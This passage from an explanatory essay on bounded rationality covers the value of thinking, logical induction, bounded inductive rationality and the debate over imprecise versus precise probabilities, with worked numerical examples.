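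An agent can also go wrong by valuing one computation at a time. Suppose A is worth 5 and B is estimated at 4, but B's value depends on two independent unknowns, each equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.8. An hour of thinking resolves one unknown. After one hour, B's estimate is 4.8 or 3.2, and A is still better, so the first hour on its own is worth nothing. But two hours have a 25% chance of showing that B is worth 5.6, so together they are worth 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. If the two hours cost less than that, the agent should at least start thinking, but it won't if it looks only one hour ahead.

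### Good's type II rationality and its successors

In 1971, I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which is ordinary expected utility maximisation, from type II rationality, which takes the cost of deliberation into account. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) reports that he discussed chess programs as one application. A chess program can't examine every line of play, so it has to choose which lines to examine and when to stop and move.

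In their book *Do the Right Thing* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a method for controlling search. Their programs estimate how likely each computation is to change the choice of move, and how much better the new move would be. The programs run the most valuable computation and repeat until none is worth the time it takes. To make these estimates quick to compute, Russell and Wefald assumed that the program would act immediately after the next computation, so their method can miss cases like the two hours above.

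Russell and Subramanian ask instead which program would do best on a given machine in a given environment. They call such a program bounded-optimal. It need not resemble a program that would find the perfect answer given unlimited time, and they believe, but have not proved, that simple designs of the latter kind may be poor starting points. They also say that Simon's work on satisficing described various real systems but produced no general theory of how to design a bounded agent.

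Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) describes a method now called resource-rational analysis.

1. The researcher describes the problem a person faces and its ideal solution.
2. The researcher proposes a set of procedures the mind might use, and what each costs.
3. The researcher works out which procedure gives the best balance of accuracy and cost.
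4. The researcher compares that procedure's predictions with what people do, and revises the assumptions if they don't match.

An apparent bias may turn out to be sensible once the effort of thinking is counted. But almost any mistake looks sensible if the researcher can choose how much weight to give that effort after seeing the data, so the method is most convincing when the weight is set by separate evidence.

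### Deciding from one sample

People often choose as if they had imagined only one or a few possibilities, sampled at random according to their probabilities. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) shows that, under reasonable assumptions about how long each sample takes, people can earn the most in the long run by making many quick decisions from very few samples, even though more samples would improve each decision.

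A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a person must say which of two answers is right, and the probability that the first is right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person draws samples and gives the answer that comes up more often. The last column assumes that giving an answer takes ten times as long as drawing a sample.

| Samples | Share of answers that are right | Right answers in the time 1,000 samples take |
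|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 61 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 54 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 48 |
| 101 | 74.8% | 7 |
| No limit | 75.0% | – |

The first sample raises accuracy from 50% to 66.7%, and all further samples add a total of only 8.3 percentage points. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, one sample is best unless answering takes more than 39 times as long as drawing a sample. If a wrong answer instead scores −1, three samples are better than one when answering takes more than nine times as long.

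A person who decides by drawing one sample picks almost at random when the answers are close in probability, and almost always correctly when they are far apart. If one answer has a probability of 0.55, this person is right 50.5% of the time, compared with 55% for someone who always picks the likelier answer. If the probability is 0.95, the figures are 90.5% and 95%. The gap is never more than 12.5 percentage points. Drawing one sample requires no credal set and no rule for deciding which answers are acceptable.

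The saving depends on samples taking little computation to draw, which may not be the case. In the earlier encoding of a logical formula, a single sample of the variables, given that the formula is true, would solve the satisfiability problem, so drawing even one sample is NP-hard for problems like that one.

### Notes on how far an estimate might move

A probability of 0.8 for a thoroughly tested machine part and a probability of 0.8 for a hurried guess about politics look the same, although the guess is more likely to change. Defenders of credal sets can represent the difference with a narrow range and a wide one. In the 2024 exchange with DiGiovanni, a commenter using the name RHollerith proposed keeping one number and adding notes about how sensitive it is. RHollerith's example has a probability of 0.8 with two notes:

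- There is a 50% chance that eight hours of thought, with a computer and an internet connection, would change the odds by at least a factor of two.
- There is a 25% chance that the odds will have changed that much in a year even without any time set aside to think.

A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Halving those odds gives a probability of about 0.67, and doubling them gives about 0.89. The first note therefore means that eight hours have an even chance of moving the probability outside that range.

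Notes like these are useful for deciding whether to think. Suppose a ticket costs £700 and pays £1,000 if some claim is true, and the agent expects eight hours of thought to have these results:

| Chance | Probability of the claim after thinking | Expected profit from the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.6 | −£100 |
| 50% | 0.85 | £150 |
| 25% | 0.9 | £200 |

The three probabilities must average 0.8, because an agent that expected its estimate to rise should raise it now. Without thinking, the agent buys the ticket for an expected profit of £100. Thinking would save it £100 a quarter of the time, so the eight hours are worth £25. If the ticket cost £500, the agent would buy it in all three cases and thinking would be worth nothing, even though its estimate would be just as unstable. As with unfinished sums, the agent could not calculate the £25 from the range 0.6 to 0.9 alone.

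DiGiovanni agreed that probabilities of probabilities can represent how stable a belief is. But he said that imprecise probabilities go further, because an agent may not know what probabilities to give the possible results of further thought, or what probabilities to give those probabilities, and so on. Notes on sensitivity therefore replace credal sets as a way to mark thinking left unfinished because computation is limited. They don't address the view that the evidence leaves the right number undetermined however long the agent thinks.

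### Probabilities for mathematical statements

The 10% chance in the example with A and B was a probability for the result of a computation that the agent had not performed. Standard probability theory does not allow such a probability, as Savage's example of a bet on a digit of π showed. If one statement follows from another, it must be at least as probable. So if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, an agent that obeys the theory must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

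Good suggested a way around this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The agent imagines an accomplice who knows the digit but won't reveal it, then assigns ordinary probabilities to what the accomplice knows. This avoids the contradiction because the probabilities are about the accomplice's knowledge instead of the digit itself, but it doesn't determine what they should be. Other theorists keep the usual laws of probability as the standard and measure how far an agent falls short of it.

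*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that obeying the laws of probability takes computation, so we can't expect estimates made with limited resources to obey them. It adds that many theories of bounded rationality nevertheless require agents to use probabilities for the results of unfinished computations. A bounded agent that keeps one estimate for each quantity therefore usually has a collection of numbers that may be inconsistent, rather than a single probability distribution, and it needs a standard other than the laws of probability for judging them.

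### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes such a standard, treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Kaarel mentioned it as a promising direction for agents that fall short of the ideal.

1. Each day, a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
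2. The reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each statement. A share in the statement pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is any strategy that a program can work out in polynomial time.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. "Possible" here means consistent with the theorems proved so far.

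A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy is quick to compute can exploit its prices, though it may lose some money to such traders. This is weaker than the traditional requirement that nobody should be able to construct a set of bets on which the reasoner is certain to lose.

Suppose the reasoner sets a price of 15 cents every day on the claim that a remote digit of π, a different one each day, is a 7. A trader that sells one share a day pays out $1 about one day in ten, so it makes about 5 cents a day on average. Its gains would grow without limit, so the reasoner can't keep setting the price at 15 cents. If no efficient method predicts the digits, the reasoner's prices must approach 10 cents. The reasoner ends up with a sensible probability for each digit long before it could calculate the digit.

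A trader's orders must change continuously with the prices, because otherwise some statements could have no stable price. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. A trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling does neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can set its price there.

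Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion. Each day their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one, with less weight on those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most $1/2ⁿ on day n, so its total gain stays below $1. They also prove that a logical inductor's beliefs become consistent in the limit and that it learns many patterns among mathematical statements faster than deduction can prove them.

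These guarantees can take a very long time to have any effect. According to the proof, trader number k with a budget of $b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader number 20 with a budget of $10, that is about $3.2 billion. At 5 cents a day, the trader would need about 64 billion days to reach the limit. The proof doesn't rule out prices that stay wrong for that long, though the algorithm might correct them much sooner.

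Each day's calculation also takes a very long time, because the algorithm keeps traders within their budgets by considering every combination of truth values for the basic statements they trade. Fifty statements have as many combinations as Schwarz's 50 propositions. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that the definition doesn't depend on allowing traders exactly polynomial time. If traders had less time, the reasoner could run faster but would miss more patterns.

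Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, converges slowly and doesn't choose what to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task. So logical induction shows that an agent can have reasonable single probabilities for things it hasn't worked out, but doesn't help the agent decide whether an hour's thought is worth 0.4.

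### Bounded inductive rationality

To maximise expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities, an agent would need to know what would happen if it took options that it never takes, and it gets no feedback about those. It could get some by occasionally choosing at random, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) don't think rationality should require this. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, they propose judging an agent only by the rewards it receives.

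In their theory, an agent faces a series of decisions. In each round it picks an option, states an estimate of its reward between 0 and 1, and then gets the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward in every round. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it gets.
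- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in every round the agent can take either a sure payment, which varies, or the value of a remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. The agent would always receive what was promised, so it can't go on estimating less than the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, following this hypothesis earns 0.5 on average, so the agent can't go on estimating less than 0.49 either.

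Other hypotheses promise amounts even closer to 0.5. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of 0.5 and the sure payment, and the agent must earn that much on average. To do so, it must, in nearly all rounds, take the digit when the sure payment is below 0.5 and the sure payment when it is above 0.5.

The theory also covers cases that produce a contradiction for an agent that knows every logical truth. Suppose one option is worth 0.5, and the other is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew its choice in advance would always want to make the opposite one. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to choose the first option.

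Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. In each round the hypotheses bid by promising rewards, and none can bid more than it owns. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays the amount it promised and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money, but every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so it can eventually bid again. The agent needs more computing time than its slowest hypotheses, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent needs some extra time if it considers every hypothesis that runs within a given time limit.

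The theory guarantees good results only in the limit, and the allowances show how long those results can take. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that hypothesis number i might receive an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. The table compares this schedule with one that has larger allowances and also meets their conditions.

| Allowance in round n | Rounds before the tenth hypothesis has received 0.5 | Cap on average overestimation after 660 rounds |
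|---|---|---|
| 1/(n × i²) | about 3 × 10²¹ | 0.02 |
| 1/(√n × i²) | about 660 | 0.12 |

If the tenth hypothesis is a good one and needs 0.5 to win an auction, the agent may not live long enough to test it under the first schedule. The second schedule lets the agent test it much earlier, but the agent may overestimate its rewards by more in the meantime.

Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can tell an agent how best to use ten hours of computing on any given problem. In their own, less ambitious theory, agents have to learn from repeated decisions and aim only for the best reward in the current round. The theory offers no guarantee to someone facing a single important choice.

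### Deciding how long to think

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. An agent that wants to know whether an hour of thought is worthwhile should apparently first work out whether that question is worth considering, and so on without end. Savage may have had this regress in mind when he suspected that counting the cost of thinking would lead to paradox.

The stakes often shrink quickly from one level to the next. Suppose the hour of thought about A and B costs 0.35, and the agent isn't sure about the 10% chance that B is worth 9. It thinks the chance could equally well be 5% or 15%. The hour's expected gain is then 0.2 or 0.6, so after its cost it is worth −0.15 or 0.25. The average is 0.05, so the agent should think. Finding out beforehand which figure is right would let the agent skip the hour in the bad case, which is worth

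½ × 0.15 = 0.075

An agent that ignores the further question loses at most 0.075, less than a fifth of the 0.4 at stake in the original decision about whether to think. Questions about that question will probably matter even less, but the stakes are not guaranteed to shrink. If the agent had overlooked a small chance that B was worth 10,000, a few minutes spent checking whether to think might be worth more than the agent had estimated the whole original problem to be worth.

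In *How to Decide How to Decide How to…*, the economist Barton Lipman (1991) showed that one can represent the endless regress of decisions about how to decide as a single well-defined problem. This answers the objection that optimal choice makes no sense for a bounded agent. It doesn't give the agent a way to find that choice, because the single problem may be much harder than the original one.

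In practice, an agent has to end the regress with a procedure that it doesn't evaluate. Russell and Wefald's programs estimate the value of a computation with a formula that is quick to compute, and they don't evaluate whether to use the formula. Under bounded optimality, the program's designer does the evaluation and can spend years on it before the program has to act. But Oesterheld and colleagues note that designing boundedly optimal agents is hard in general, and the designer has limited computing power too.

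An agent can sometimes avoid deciding how long to think. Suppose its method gives better answers with more running time, but the agent must set that time in advance and doesn't know when it will have to act. It can run the method for one minute, then start again and run it for two, then four, then eight. If it has to act just before the eight-minute run finishes, it has spent almost 15 minutes and has the answer from the four-minute run. Once the first run is finished, the agent always has an answer at least as good as it would have got from a single run lasting a quarter of the time spent. This works when someone else sets the deadline, but it doesn't help an agent decide for itself when to stop.

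The regress also arises for agents that don't keep single estimates. A satisficer has to decide how long to spend setting its aspiration level, and an agent with a credal set has to decide how long to spend narrowing its bounds. But the regress does refute the claim that a bounded agent can always do as well as its limits allow by counting the cost of thinking.

### Whether the calculation assumes what is in dispute

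An agent needs numbers to calculate the value of thinking, and defenders of credal sets may doubt that it has them. If the chance that B is worth 9 is somewhere between 5% and 15%, the expected gain from an hour of thinking is between 0.2 and 0.6. If the hour costs 0.4, maximality permits the agent either to think or not to. An agent with imprecise beliefs may therefore be unable to tell whether it should try to make them more precise.

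In another discussion with DiGiovanni, a commenter said that vague probabilities need not be fundamentally indeterminate. The commenter's view was that making them more precise is often not worth the effort, and that at any moment we have a rather vague idea of where they would end up after more thought. DiGiovanni answered that if an agent's estimate of where its thinking would end up is itself indeterminate, the agent has no particular reason to adopt a precise probability now.

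This is a good reply to anyone who claims that the agent's number is correct, but it is weaker if the agent treats the number only as a working figure. In the example, an agent that uses 10% may choose wrongly between thinking and stopping, but it loses at most 0.2 if the true figure is between 5% and 15%. An agent that refuses to use any number must still make that choice, and it can lose just as much.

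### Correct in principle and unwise in practice

Another commenter asked DiGiovanni to separate the question of what an agent should ultimately aim for from the question of how real people should make decisions. The commenter thought that a sufficiently enlightened agent should aim to maximise expected value under a precise distribution, but that whether real people should calculate this way is a messy empirical question. In the commenter's view, people usually do well to act on their best estimates, as long as they allow for errors in their models, pay attention to what could go wrong, and keep to some firm ethical rules. The commenter expected a policy based on ranges of probability to do worse, and suspected DiGiovanni of using facts about our practical situation to argue against precision in principle.

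DiGiovanni rejected the diagnosis. He said he does reject precision in principle, but not because precise calculation is hard, and he doesn't claim that rules based on ranges perform better. He thinks the principles for forming beliefs shouldn't depend on what works, but the beliefs they support do depend on an agent's situation, including how ambiguous its evidence is. Similarly, he said, a precise agent ultimately cares about what actually happens and uses expected value only because its situation leaves it uncertain.

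The computational argument for credal sets requires that precise probabilities be correct in principle but that ranges work better in practice. The commenter agrees that precise probabilities are correct in principle but denies that ranges work better in practice. DiGiovanni rejects the claim about principle and doesn't make the one about practice. Whether ranges work better in practice is an empirical question that could be tested by comparing agents with the same computing time. The simulated bettors provide some evidence that they don't, though only from one simple, repeated task.
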